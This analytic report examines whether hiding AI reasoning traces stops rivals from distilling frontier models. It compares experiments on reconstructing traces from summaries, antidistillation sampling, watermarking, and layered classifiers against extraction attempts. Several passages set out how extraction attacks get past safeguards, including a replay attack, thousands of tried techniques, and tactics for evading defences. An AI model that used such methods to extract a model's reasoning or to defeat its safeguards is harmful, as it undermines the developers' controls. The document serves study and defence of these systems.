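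The table gives the results for one of the two students, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The helper here was a distilled version of R1 with 1.5 billion weights. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, JEEBench contains questions from the entrance exam for India's engineering colleges, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Training data from R1 | MATH500 | JEEBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
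| None | 71.2% | 28.3% | 28.9% |
| Answers | 61.0% | 21.6% | 25.4% |
| Answers and summaries | 63.0% | 24.0% | 25.6% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers | 66.4% | 29.7% | 26.2% |
| Traces reconstructed from answers and summaries | 71.8% | 36.3% | 30.9% |
| Full traces | 72.2% | 43.7% | 33.2% |

Training the student, Qwen, on the unmodified answers and summaries made it worse than it was before, but training it on reconstructed traces improved it. On JEEBench, reconstructed traces raised its score by 8.0 points, compared with 15.4 for full traces, and on LiveCodeBench they also gave about half of the gain from full traces. MATH500 is less informative, because even full traces barely raised Qwen's score, which probably already reflected earlier training for that kind of question. With reconstructed traces, the other student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, got about half of the full-trace gain on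 MATH500 and all of it on JEEBench, but every kind of training lowered its LiveCodeBench score.

When Zhang and colleagues used R1 as the helper, training on some of the reconstructions worked better than training on R1's real traces, and Qwen reached 74.4% on MATH500 with them. R1's real traces contain many abandoned attempts, whereas a model that already has the answer can write a direct solution. A real distiller would rarely be in this position, though, since anyone who has the teacher's traces doesn't need to reconstruct them.

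### A commercial teacher

To test their attack on a commercial model, Zhang and colleagues bought 10,000 answers with summaries from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for $173.28. Training on the reconstructed traces raised a Llama student's MATH500 score from 42.1% to 52.4%, while training on the raw summaries and answers lowered it to 16.4%. Most of the 36-point gap between the two trained students therefore comes from the damage done by the raw summaries, so the gap overstates the attack's benefit.

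The choice of helper also matters. With R1 as the helper, Qwen reached 43.7% on JEEBench, the same score it reached when trained on R1's own traces without any output from GPT-5.4 mini. R1 is about as good as GPT-5.4 mini on these tests, so a distiller could have saved the $173. With the weak helper, GPT-5.4 mini's output did make a difference. Qwen scored 31.6% on JEEBench when trained on reconstructed traces and 19.7% when trained on the helper's own. But 31.6% is 3.3 points above the untrained student's score, and the student's LiveCodeBench score fell by the same amount.

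When R1 was the helper, Qwen's score on JEEBench rose from 38.8% with 5,000 questions to 44.5% with 15,000, and a firm running a real campaign would collect far more. Zhang and colleagues expect reconstruction to help most when the teacher is well ahead of every model whose traces the distiller can read. This is plausible, and it is the case that worries developers, but GPT-5.4 mini did not have that kind of lead.

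### The same comparison after reinforcement learning

None of Zhang's student models went through reinforcement learning after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues argue that tests which stop at distillation are misleading, because a capable rival would keep training. Their attack is also simpler, since it uses a small off-the-shelf model to expand the summaries without training it for the task.

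They began with a teacher whose traces they could read, a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion weights trained with reinforcement learning. The student was the base version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights, which was not trained to follow instructions. A third model summarised the teacher's reasoning on about 8,000 mathematics questions, and the instruction-following version of the same Llama wrote the reconstructions. They tested the student on the school word problems in GSM8K and on two harder sets, Minerva Math and MATH500.

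| Student's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Reconstructed traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Reconstructed traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| Full traces, second round of both | 48.4% | 26.1% | 22.4% |
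| Reconstructed traces, second round of both | 49.0% | 23.5% | 20.6% |

Right after distillation, the student trained on full traces scored higher on every test than the student trained on summaries. After reinforcement learning, the two were level on the harder sets, and both scored well above the student trained without a teacher. Javaheri and colleagues take this to mean that the summaries revealed the parts of the reasoning that mattered.

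On the easy set, however, the student with reconstructed traces scored 12 points below the other student, and even below the one with no teacher. Javaheri and colleagues attribute this to training data that covered easy questions poorly, and point out that a distiller would mostly want help with hard ones. A second round with harder questions supports their explanation, since it closed the gap on GSM8K. But it also opened gaps on the harder sets, of 2.6 points on Minerva Math and 1.8 on MATH500. The MATH500 gap is nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. Minerva Math has about ten times as many questions, so chance is less likely there. The authors acknowledge that a small difference may emerge with more training.

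The study then tested three commercial teachers: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash. It also obtained full traces from Claude and GPT for comparison, using a variant of the replay attack that still worked on Microsoft's servers. After reinforcement learning, students with full traces averaged 29.1% (Claude) and 28.8% (GPT) over the three tests, against 24.3% with no teacher. Students with reconstructed traces did about as well as those with full traces. The summaries differ considerably in style, and Claude's are the shortest, but all three had enough detail for the reconstruction to work.

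Further runs showed that the useful information came from the summaries rather than from the small model that wrote the reconstructions. When that model had to solve the questions without a summary, its text gave the student no lasting benefit on the harder sets. In the open-weight experiment, training directly on summaries didn't help after reinforcement learning either.

The student learned slightly more from the open-weight Qwen teacher, with an average of 30.5%, than from Claude or GPT, even though both are far stronger. The way the researchers formatted the traces may explain part of the difference, but the result also suggests that a student this small can't absorb much from a strong teacher. If so, this student may be unable to use the parts of a strong model's reasoning that a summary leaves out, and the test can't show whether omitting them would hurt a larger student.

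### Why reinforcement learning can close the gap

Reinforcement learning can only build on problems that a student sometimes solves. The measure for this is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at problem $j$ succeeds with probability $p_j$, then over $M$ problems

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(1-(1-p_j)^k\Big)$$

With $k=1$ this is ordinary accuracy. Suppose a test has two easy problems and two hard ones, and three students take it.

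| Student | Chance on each easy problem | Chance on each hard problem | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Full traces | 40% | 20% | 30% | 99% |
| Reconstructed traces | 30% | 10% | 20% | 91% |

The student with no teacher is the most accurate, but more reinforcement learning will hardly improve it, because it never solves a hard problem and so never earns a reward for one. The two distilled students are less accurate and ten points apart, but each will usually solve every problem at least once in 16 attempts. Reinforcement learning can make those successes frequent, and both students may end up near 90% on all four problems, so the gap between them after distillation is a poor predictor of their final accuracy.

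The argument fails if the summary omits something the student cannot find for itself. Suppose the hard problems need a trick that appears in the trace but not in the summary, and the student with reconstructed traces finds it once in 2,000 attempts. The student then has a 0.8% chance of finding it at least once in 16 attempts. This gives it almost nothing to learn from, and the gap remains however long training continues at that rate. Whether secrecy works in the long run therefore depends on how often summaries omit such steps.

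Javaheri and colleagues measured pass@k by drawing 256 answers to each question from several models. Distillation raised pass@k more than reinforcement learning did when $k$ was large.

They also offer a mathematical reason. On average, fine-tuning on a teacher's text minimises a measure of the distance between the teacher's probabilities $p_T$ and the student's $p_S$:

$$D(p_T\,\|\,p_S)=\sum_x p_T(x)\,\log\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}$$

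Here $x$ runs over the possible responses. Suppose a problem has two sound methods. The teacher uses each half of the time, while the student uses one almost always and the other once in a million attempts. Then $D$ is about 6.2, and it grows without limit as the student uses the second method less often. Distillation therefore pushes a student to use every method the teacher uses at least occasionally. In doing so, the student also gives some probability to wrong answers, which lowers its accuracy.

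Reinforcement learning with a bonus for variety minimises the same measure, but with the two distributions swapped and the real teacher replaced by an ideal one that favours correct answers and treats them all alike. In the example, the swapped measure can't exceed 0.69 even if the student drops the second method altogether. The student is therefore under little pressure to keep that method and settles on whatever already works. The paper presents this account of pass@k as speculative. The formulas describe the goal of training, which real training with limited data may not reach.

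The benefit of distilling before reinforcement learning also depends on the student. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, distilling first added 6.2 points to the average score of the 3-billion-weight Llama and 6.8 to that of Google's Gemma 2B, but only 0.5 to 1.3 points for three small Qwen2.5 models, which were already good at mathematics for their size. When Javaheri and colleagues repeated the main comparison with Qwen2.5 students, it made no difference whether they trained on full traces, reconstructed traces or none. Other small models did too poorly to be useful. The finding that reconstructed traces are as good as full ones therefore comes from a single student model.

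### What the summary adds to the visible answer

A developer who also withheld the summary would gain little protection on mathematics, because the answer usually contains a worked solution. When Zhang and colleagues left GPT-5.4 mini's summaries out of the reconstruction, Qwen's score on JEEBench fell from 43.7% to 41.6%. The summary mattered more when the distiller had a weak helper. In the test on R1, leaving it out lowered Qwen's score by 6.6 points on JEEBench and 5.4 on MATH500.

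Summaries seem to matter more for agents, models that carry out long tasks through a series of commands. The customer sees every command, because the customer's software runs it, but the command doesn't include the reasoning behind it. *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) trained students on such commands with the reasoning left blank. To preserve the students' usual way of thinking, it also trained them to stay close to text they had written earlier. When a student was then allowed to reason again, it reasoned in its own style but acted like the teacher.

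Kopiczko and colleagues tested students on AppWorld, where an agent does everyday jobs in simulated apps. Their main student, Qwen3-4B, started with a success rate of 7%. Training it on the actions of an open-weight teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, raised this to 18%. Adding short summaries of the teacher's reasoning raised it to 35%, a larger gain than the actions alone had given. A larger student with 32 billion weights went from 12% to 25% on actions alone.

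The same method works on a commercial teacher. After training on GPT-5.6 Luna's visible outputs and the summaries from its API, the small student succeeded at 48% of AppWorld's tasks, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 3% to 28%. These are large gains on the kind of work distillers mainly want to copy. The student never saw Luna's hidden reasoning, and nobody had to attack the encryption.

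They do not contradict Anthropic's result on SWE-bench Verified. A student that can fix 3% of the problems has a lot to learn, and it can learn much of that from the commands, such as how to find the right file and run the tests. Anthropic's student scored 71.8% even with summaries. The problems it still failed were presumably harder, and the summary may well have dropped the parts of the trace it needed to solve them.

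### Weighing the two sets of results

The most important difference between the experiments is probably the length of the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6's traces on Javaheri and colleagues' questions had a median length of 175 tokens, or about 130 words. One of the summaries they published, for a counting problem, gives the formula, the numbers and the result, which is the whole solution, so hiding the full trace protects almost nothing. R1's traces in Zhang's experiment were about 35 times as long on average, and reconstruction recovered about half of the gain on most of the informative tests. OpenAI let its students reason for up to about 520,000 tokens and found a clear gap. This pattern makes sense because a 50,000-token trace can contain false starts, checks and small discoveries that no short summary could include. But the three experiments also differ in their students, tasks and training,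 so length may not be the only cause.

Javaheri and colleagues could not afford reinforcement learning on models larger than 3 billion weights, while the firms accused of distillation train models hundreds of times that size. A larger student model can learn from subtler material, which would make full traces more valuable to it, but it is also better at filling in missing steps, which would make them less valuable. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

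OpenAI's gap of eight to ten points may overstate how much hiding the reasoning hinders a competent distiller. According to the press account, OpenAI's second student trained on the raw summaries. In both Zhang's and Javaheri's experiments, raw summaries were poor training material, but students learned much more from the same summaries after reconstruction. Anthropic's 8.6 points may be too high for the same reason if its student also trained on raw summaries.

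OpenAI described its reinforcement learning as light, so its students may not have come close to their limits. The gap shrank on one cyber test and grew on the other, so the two tests don't show where further training would lead. Anthropic's evaluations may be even less informative about where students end up after further training. According to Javaheri and colleagues, the evaluation in Anthropic's August risk report measured students straight after distillation. Javaheri and colleagues' own students were furthest apart at that stage.

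Each side also got the result that suited it. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their traces, which somewhat disadvantages customers, and would like to show that doing so is worthwhile. Outsiders cannot repeat their tests without the traces. However, OpenAI did publish the result at the small budget, which counts against its conclusion. The academics set out to show that a defence fails, and showing this makes a better paper than a null result. But they have published most of their code, so others can check their work on other models.

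Full traces probably give a strong student model a real advantage on long, difficult tasks, but little or none on problems that take a page to solve. Hiding the traces is more likely to delay a rival with plenty of computing power than to stop it.

### An experiment that would decide

A better test would use long programming or security tasks and a strong open-weight teacher, whose traces researchers can generate freely. It would train five identical copies of a large student on the same questions. The first would get nothing from the teacher, the second its visible actions and answers, the third raw summaries, the fourth reconstructed traces and the fifth full traces. The summaries should imitate those that commercial APIs return, as Zhang's did. Zhang's summaries had a median length of 537 tokens, compared with 592 for GPT-5.4 mini's.

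The researchers would then train all the students with reinforcement learning until their scores stopped rising, testing them along the way at several reasoning budgets. They would have to repeat each run, because a two-point difference between single runs means little. They should also record pass@k before reinforcement learning begins. That would show whether the reconstructed traces had left some problems practically out of the students' reach, before anyone paid for the rest of the training.

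OpenAI could run a cheaper version now because it already has the teacher, the traces and two of the students. It would need to train a third student on reconstructed traces and train all three for longer.

If the student trained on reconstructed traces levelled off below the one trained on full traces, hiding the traces would protect abilities that a rival could not otherwise get from the teacher. If it caught up, we would need to know how much extra reinforcement learning that took. If it took only a tenth more, hiding the trace would be almost pointless against a serious rival. Needing ten times as much would seriously hinder Chinese firms, which are short of the chips that reinforcement learning requires.

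## Changing the answers so that they teach less

Customers must be able to read a model's answers, so encryption cannot hide those answers from a distiller. Researchers have tried to produce text that is useful to people but poor training data. They mostly test their methods on full reasoning traces from small open-weight models, because they can read and alter those traces freely. Frontier developers no longer show such traces. If one of these methods worked, developers could show full traces again, or at least protect the summaries and worked solutions that customers still see.

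### Antidistillation sampling

A language model can usually continue a sentence in several acceptable ways. In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Savani, Trockman and colleagues use this to choose tokens that would harm a student model trained on them. The developer does not know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy student.

The developer first picks a test, such as a set of mathematics problems, and measures the proxy's loss on it, $\ell(\theta_P)$, where $\theta_P$ stands for the proxy's weights. A higher loss means a worse model. If the proxy took one small training step on a token $x$, its loss would change in proportion to

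$$\Delta(x) = \big\langle \nabla \ell(\theta_P),\ \nabla \log p(x \mid x_{1:t};\theta_P)\big\rangle$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ lists how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The other gradient lists how training on $x$ would move each weight. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. If the result is positive, learning the token would make the proxy worse at the test, which is what the developer wants.

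Working this out separately for every token in the vocabulary would be far too slow. Savani and colleagues compute the gradient $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$ once, before any customer asks a question, and store a second copy of the proxy with its weights moved a tiny step $\varepsilon$ in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at the test. At each position in the text, the server runs both copies and compares their probabilities:

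$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P+\varepsilon g)-\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\,\theta_P)}{\varepsilon}$$

This gives approximately the same number as before, for all tokens at once. A token gets a high score if the worsened copy is more likely to write it than the original. The server adds the score to the teacher's own log-probability and draws the next token from

$$p(x) \propto \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\tau}\log p(x\mid x_{1:t};\theta_T) + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\Big)$$

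where $\theta_T$ stands for the teacher's weights, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength. At $\lambda=0$ the teacher writes as usual.

Suppose the teacher has written "1071 is 2 × 462 with" and only three tokens can follow. With $\tau=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the numbers might look like this:

| Next token | Proxy | Worsened copy | Score $\hat\Delta$ | Teacher, $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.1$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
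|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "147" | 60% | 59.4% | −1 | 70% | 65% | 40% | 13% |
| "a" | 30% | 30.3% | +1 | 25% | 28% | 39% | 35% |
| "perhaps" | 10% | 10.3% | +3 | 5% | 7% | 21% | 52% |

At a strength of 0.1 the text hardly changes. At 1 the teacher usually leaves out the number that the calculation needs, which makes the trace worse for a human reader as well as for the student.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of 7 billion weights, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student, so the student came from a different family than the proxy. At a setting where the teacher still got 70% of problems right, students trained on its traces did worse than before training. Raising the temperature did the same damage only when it cut the teacher's accuracy to 20%. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026)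 puts the loss at about 40% of the student's accuracy for 20% of the teacher's.

Allouah and colleagues found that a milder setting lowered the teacher's accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K) from 87% to 82% and the student's from 57% to 34%. The teacher therefore gave about 40% more wrong answers. It also took 2.9 times as long to respond. The slowdown would probably be smaller at a frontier developer, because the proxy in this test had nearly half as many weights as the teacher and the server had to run it twice for every token.

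### Rewriting the trace or retraining the teacher

Ma and colleagues leave the teacher alone and have another language model rewrite each trace before the customer sees it. They state the aim as two conditions on the rewriting method $R$:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{clean}})-\mathrm{Acc}(S_R) > \delta, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(T)-\mathrm{Acc}(T_R)\le \epsilon$$

A student trained on rewritten traces ($S_R$) must be less accurate than one trained on the originals ($S_{\text{clean}}$) by more than a large margin $\delta$. The teacher with rewriting ($T_R$) may be less accurate than the teacher without it ($T$) by at most a small margin $\epsilon$. Ma and colleagues also require the rewritten trace to keep the original's meaning, which rules out inserting gibberish.

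The researchers had a language model propose instructions for the rewriting model, trained proxy students on the resulting traces, and measured how much the students' accuracy fell. The language model then used these scores to propose better instructions. Students trained on traces rewritten with the best instruction scored below 20% on both GSM8K and the competition problems in MATH. The largest reduction in accuracy was 61.3%. Using gradients to alter tokens directly worked less well.

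The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on MATH because the rewriting model corrected the teacher's mistakes. The teacher had 7 billion weights, and the rewriting model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, had about 120 billion. A developer protecting its best model has no stronger model to correct it, so the experiment does not show that a frontier developer could meet the second condition. The developer would also have to pay to generate every trace and then rewrite it.

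It is also hard to see why correct traces would teach a student so little if they kept their meaning, so they may not have kept it. Allouah and colleagues tested this method too and found that it could considerably reduce the quality of the traces.

In *DOGe*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) retrain only the teacher's last layer, which gives each token its score. The training rewards correct answers and, on the reasoning tokens only, pushes the teacher's probabilities away from those of a proxy student. After 100 training steps, one teacher's accuracy on four tests had changed by −2.4 to +1.5 points. A small Gemma student trained on that teacher's output scored 20 to 39 points lower than one trained on ordinary output. The method adds no computation when the teacher answers.

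The margin for error is narrow, though. When Li and colleagues made the adversarial part of the training about three times as strong, both teacher and student scored nearly zero. Even at the normal setting, one published trace mixes languages and stray words before reaching the right answer. A trace they present as a success contains extra expressions of doubt and redundant checks, which a person would also have to read. In the comparison by Ma and colleagues, both this method and antidistillation sampling made the teacher considerably less accurate.

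### Distillers who clean up their data

The original tests of these defences assume a distiller who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. A real distiller can choose which traces to use. Allouah and colleagues describe this as a game between teacher and student. Let $v(x,y)$ be the value of an answer $y$ to a question $x$, meaning how much training on it would improve the student. Each side's best reply to the other then has a simple form:

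$$\pi_{\text{released}} \propto \pi_{\text{original}}\;e^{-\lambda v}, \qquad \pi_{\text{student}} \propto \pi_{\text{released}}\;e^{\eta v}$$

The teacher makes valuable answers rarer, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly it does so. The student gives more weight in training to the valuable answers it receives, by an amount that depends on $\eta$. Antidistillation sampling approximates the teacher's side of the game, using $v$ in place of $-\Delta$.

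If both sides measured value the same way and $\eta$ equalled $\lambda$, the two exponentials would cancel and the student would train on the teacher's original distribution. In practice the student recovers only part of the loss, because it can't give weight to a trace the teacher never wrote. The weighting is still severe, since with $\eta=1$ a trace of value 2 gets 88% of the weight when paired with a trace of value 0. The worthless traces were often easy to recognise, and one published example repeats a single word over and over.

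Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defence, called Product of Experts, which multiplies the teacher's and the proxy's probabilities:

$$p(x) \propto p_T(x)^{1-\gamma}\,p_P(x)^{\gamma}$$

A token keeps a high probability only if the weaker model could plausibly have written it too. This method needs no gradients, and a Claude model graded its reasoning traces as more readable than those from antidistillation sampling. The table shows the results on GSM8K.

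| Defence | Teacher | Student, equal weights | Student, weighted by value | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product of Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowered the scores of the teacher and the adaptive student by about five points each. Product of Experts lowered that student's score by seven points. On MATH, either defence cut a student's score from 15% to 9%, and reweighting the traces brought it back to 13%. Allouah and colleagues call these results a lower bound because their student only reweighted traces it already had and sent no new requests.

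Libon and colleagues argue that a claim to have stopped distillation means little unless it specifies the distiller. They describe a distiller by how many different questions it has, how many requests it can send, and what the API lets it control. They don't count anything it does on its own computers. They then repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling, with 5,231 questions, at five strengths that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy.

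Deleting repeated passages from the traces alone made distillation worthwhile again at all five strengths, without extra requests or knowledge of the defence. When the distiller could also send twice as many requests and ask again after a wrong answer, the student nearly matched one trained on undefended traces at the three lowest strengths. Letting the distiller also choose the first word of each answer, a feature called prefill, added about five points. With enough requests, the student then recovered almost fully at every strength. DeepSeek's API offers prefill, but Anthropic removed it starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

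A developer could limit repeated requests, but the defence gives honest customers more reason to repeat theirs. If each attempt had an independent 70% chance of being right, a customer would need an average of 1.4 attempts to get a right answer. Libon and colleagues allowed the distiller the same average number of attempts, and at the higher strengths of the defence the student's score recovered almost completely. Asking again works best in subjects like mathematics, where the distiller can tell which answers are wrong, and would help less with legal advice or essays.

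### What reinforcement learning erases

Javaheri and colleagues also tested whether the damage from antidistillation sampling lasts. They trained students with half a billion weights on traces from a teacher three times as large, at three levels of poisoning, and then trained every student further with reinforcement learning.

| Poisoning | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
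|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse than the unpoisoned student | About level with it |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | About level |
| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

The students with low or mild poisoning also ended up better than a student trained only with reinforcement learning, so even the poisoned traces were worth collecting. The students probably still learned from them to solve some hard problems occasionally, which is enough for reinforcement learning to build on. High poisoning did lasting damage, but it also made the teacher's answers too bad to sell. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial model.

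The result comes from one tiny student from the Qwen family. Javaheri and colleagues warn that findings about reinforcement learning on some Qwen models do not carry over to others, so they used a Llama student for their main experiment on summaries. They also did not test trace rewriting or retraining the teacher's last layer. Ma and colleagues tried two countermeasures against their own method, paraphrasing the traces and giving more weight to their key steps, and both made students worse. But they mainly tested students trained only with fine-tuning, so it is still unknown whether the damage survives reinforcement learning.

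### Watermarks and fingerprints

A developer that can't prevent copying may still want to prove it later. One way is to watermark the model's text with a hidden pattern. If a student model trained on that text picks up the pattern, it can serve as evidence of which teacher model the text came from. Such evidence would be valuable in disputes like those of 2026.

The standard watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list. In the experiments below, the green list is half the vocabulary and depends on the last two tokens. The server slightly raises the probability of every green token. Readers don't notice the change if it is small, but a student model trained on many such answers learns a faint preference for the same tokens.

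To test a suspect model, the developer gives it $n$ different beginnings of texts and measures the share $g$ of next tokens that are green. A model that never trained on marked text should come out near one half. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that the probability of a share at least as high as $g$ arising by chance is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

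Suppose 52% of the tokens are green. With 1,000 beginnings, this bound is 45%, which is too high to prove anything. With 10,000, it is 0.03%, so even a slight preference can become strong evidence if the developer can send enough requests.

Xu and colleagues improve the watermark by boosting each green token in proportion to the probability a proxy student gives it, since a student learns little from tokens it would almost never use. In the earlier example, the proxy gives "147" a probability of 60% and "perhaps" 10%. If both are green, "147" gets six times the boost that "perhaps" gets, whereas the standard method would boost them equally.

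They then ran 100 trials with marked training data and 100 without, using a student that differed from the proxy and whose probabilities the tester could not see. At a threshold that produced no false alarms, the new method detected 55% of the marked students and the standard one 24%. With only 100 unmarked trials, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. At these settings the teacher solved only 67% of GSM8K problems, whereas Allouah and colleagues measured 87% for the same model without a defence. A developer would therefore lose much of its model's accuracy and still miss nearly half the copies. Detection became weaker as the share of marked text in the student's training data fell.

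Ma and colleagues hide an association instead. A rewriting model inserts a phrase of the form "trigger = target" into 10% of the traces, and the developer later checks whether the student responds to the trigger with the target. The table gives results for three students, with 20 test questions per trial.

| Watermark | Teacher's accuracy | Copies detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret association, written in by a model | 91% | 99–100% | 0–2% |
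| Secret message, inserted directly | 89% | 52–100% | 0–2% |
| Green list | 71% | 0–88% | 0–1% |
| Synonym replacement | 89% | 100% | 99–100% |

The last row shows that synonym replacement flagged almost every model, whether or not it was a copy, so detection rates mean little without false alarm rates. The secret association did far better, without making the teacher worse. With only five test questions, it caught 98% and 100% of copies for two of the students, but 55% for the third.

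Ma and colleagues also attacked their own watermark. Paraphrasing the traces made the watermark easier to detect, probably because the paraphrased text still contained the association. Deleting the text around every equals sign did not remove the watermark, and it made the student much worse at mathematics. However, their paraphrasing program was from 2021. A distiller could have a current language model write a new solution from each trace and leave out anything irrelevant. Zhipu did something similar when it cleaned up extracted reasoning with Claude. Javaheri and colleagues point out that rephrasing often breaks watermarks that depend on subtle patterns in the text.

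A watermark can show that a model learned from marked text, but not how its developer got that text. People post many AI answers online, so a firm's model could pick up a rival's watermark by training on web pages. The rival would need other evidence, such as account records, to show that the firm had collected the answers itself.

### Whether text can help people without helping students

Javaheri and colleagues argue that no defence that works on one response at a time can stop distillation. If a response keeps the information that makes it useful to a person, a distiller can use another model to rebuild the reasoning from it. If the developer removes that information, honest customers lose it too. In their example, a researcher asks for a proof that a distiller could also request to train a model, and leaving out steps would harm them both.

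The argument is strong when the customer needs the content of the text. Odd wording, repetition and false doubt can confuse a student model trained on the unedited text, but the distiller can first have a model rewrite it in plain language. A defence would have to still work after this rewriting, and none of the experiments above tested rewriting by a strong model.

The argument is weaker where people and student models need different parts of the text. A customer who asks for a working program may care only whether it runs, so the developer can leave out the explanation without much harm to that customer. A student model loses more without the explanation, especially on long tasks, and this difference is the argument for hiding reasoning.

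A developer can also add decoys that honest customers never use. Libon and colleagues describe a leak of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The leak showed that Anthropic's API could add descriptions of invented tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on such sessions might learn to call tools that don't exist. Decoys like these stop working once distillers discover them and filter them out, which the leak made easier.

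The argument also omits the distiller's costs. Twice as many requests, a cleaning step and more reinforcement learning all cost money, and the delay might matter to a firm short of chips. But the defences also make answers slower and less accurate for honest customers, and the distiller's extra costs in these experiments were modest.

Developers could reduce the harm to honest customers by altering only the answers they send to suspected distillers. Xu and colleagues expect fingerprinting to work this way. Developers could then alter those answers much more strongly, since they would not mind giving a distiller bad answers. But a customer suspected by mistake would also get worse answers, with no error message to explain why, and might rely on them in a program or a medical calculation.

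## Screening requests and banning accounts

A developer that wants to send altered answers only to distillers must first identify them. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) proposes changing the style of the answers sent to flagged users. It assumes that the developer already has a detector that labels users as malicious or benign, and it doesn't address the hard part, which is making the detector accurate.

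Even if a developer encrypts reasoning blocks and binds them to their conversations, a model can restate its own reasoning when that reasoning is in its context, so developers also need to detect extraction attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore screen requests and answers. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse extraction requests and bans accounts in large groups.

### How the layers handle a request

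Suppose a customer has asked the maths tutor for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, and now tries to extract its reasoning trace. In OpenAI's system, as 日本時事新聞 describes it, an input classifier checks the request for signs of extraction. If the classifier misses them, the model may still refuse. OpenAI trained the model on past successful attacks, while trying to make sure it would still give ordinary explanations. A pupil who asks why the answer is 21 should still get the three divisions, but in a new explanation rather than a copy of the reasoning trace. An output classifier then checks the reply for leaked reasoning.

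When a model calls a tool, it passes values such as a search term, numbers for a calculator or the contents of a file. A check on the answer alone would miss any reasoning in these values. OpenAI's output classifiers check them too, and O’Shei notes that this happens before the values reach the customer. But the classifiers can't block everything that also appears in the reasoning trace, because a calculator can't work without an input such as "1071 ÷ 462".

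Several layers are better than one because an attempt has to get past all of them. If three layers each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only 0.1% of attempts would succeed. Real layers probably aren't fully independent, since a request that gets past the classifier is more likely to get past the model too. Adding layers also increases false alarms, so three layers that each wrongly stop 0.05% of honest requests will together stop almost 0.15%.

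Anthropic uses a two-stage classifier to detect extraction attempts. In a common two-stage design, a small model screens every request and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate model, which makes the final decision. If the first model flagged 2% of legitimate requests and the second confirmed 4% of those, the system would wrongly block 0.08% of legitimate requests. The drawback is that the second model never receives the attempts that the first one misses.

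### OpenAI's test

In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often six models acting as attackers could extract reasoning from a target. The attackers saw only what an outside user would see, and they adapted their approach to the target's responses. The last column below shows how many attempts a distiller would need to collect 10,000 traces at each success rate.

| Target | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards | Attempts for 10,000 traces |
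|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning on an earlier question | 54.0% | 0.2% | 18,500, then 5 million |
| Reasoning on the current question | 22.9% | 0.9% | 43,700, then 1.1 million |

These are large improvements, but a distiller can choose the easier target. The easier target was the reasoning on earlier questions for GPT-6 Astra, and is the reasoning on the current question for GPT-6.2 Astra. The distiller's best success rate therefore fell from 54.0% to 0.9%, a factor of 60 rather than the 270 in the first row.

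The model and the safeguards both changed between the two columns, so the test can't show which caused the difference. OpenAI has begun applying some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and repeating the test on that model would help separate the two effects.

A low average success rate can also include a method that works every time. The unnamed firm in Anthropic's September report tried over 12,000 techniques and built its campaign on the few that succeeded. If 0.2% of them had worked, the firm would have had 24 to choose from. One reliable method is much more useful to a distiller than many that rarely work. OpenAI advises other developers to record successful attacks and try them again whenever they update their defences, which should at least stop old methods from working again.

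OpenAI did not publish a false positive rate, the share of honest requests that the safeguards stop. This is a serious gap because a model that refused every request would score a perfect 0% on the test.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic said in October 2026 that early evidence from real use pointed to a fall of around 90 to 99% in the data distillers harvested. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the same result in terms of extracted reasoning tokens, whose number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Anthropic also put its false positive rate below 0.1%.

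The company can count only the extraction it detects, so the fall would look larger than it was if some distillers switched to a method it misses. The figure also covers only Anthropic's own platform, according to 日本時事新聞, but cloud companies such as Amazon also sell access to Claude. Protection can differ between platforms, as the replay attack that kept working on Microsoft's servers showed.

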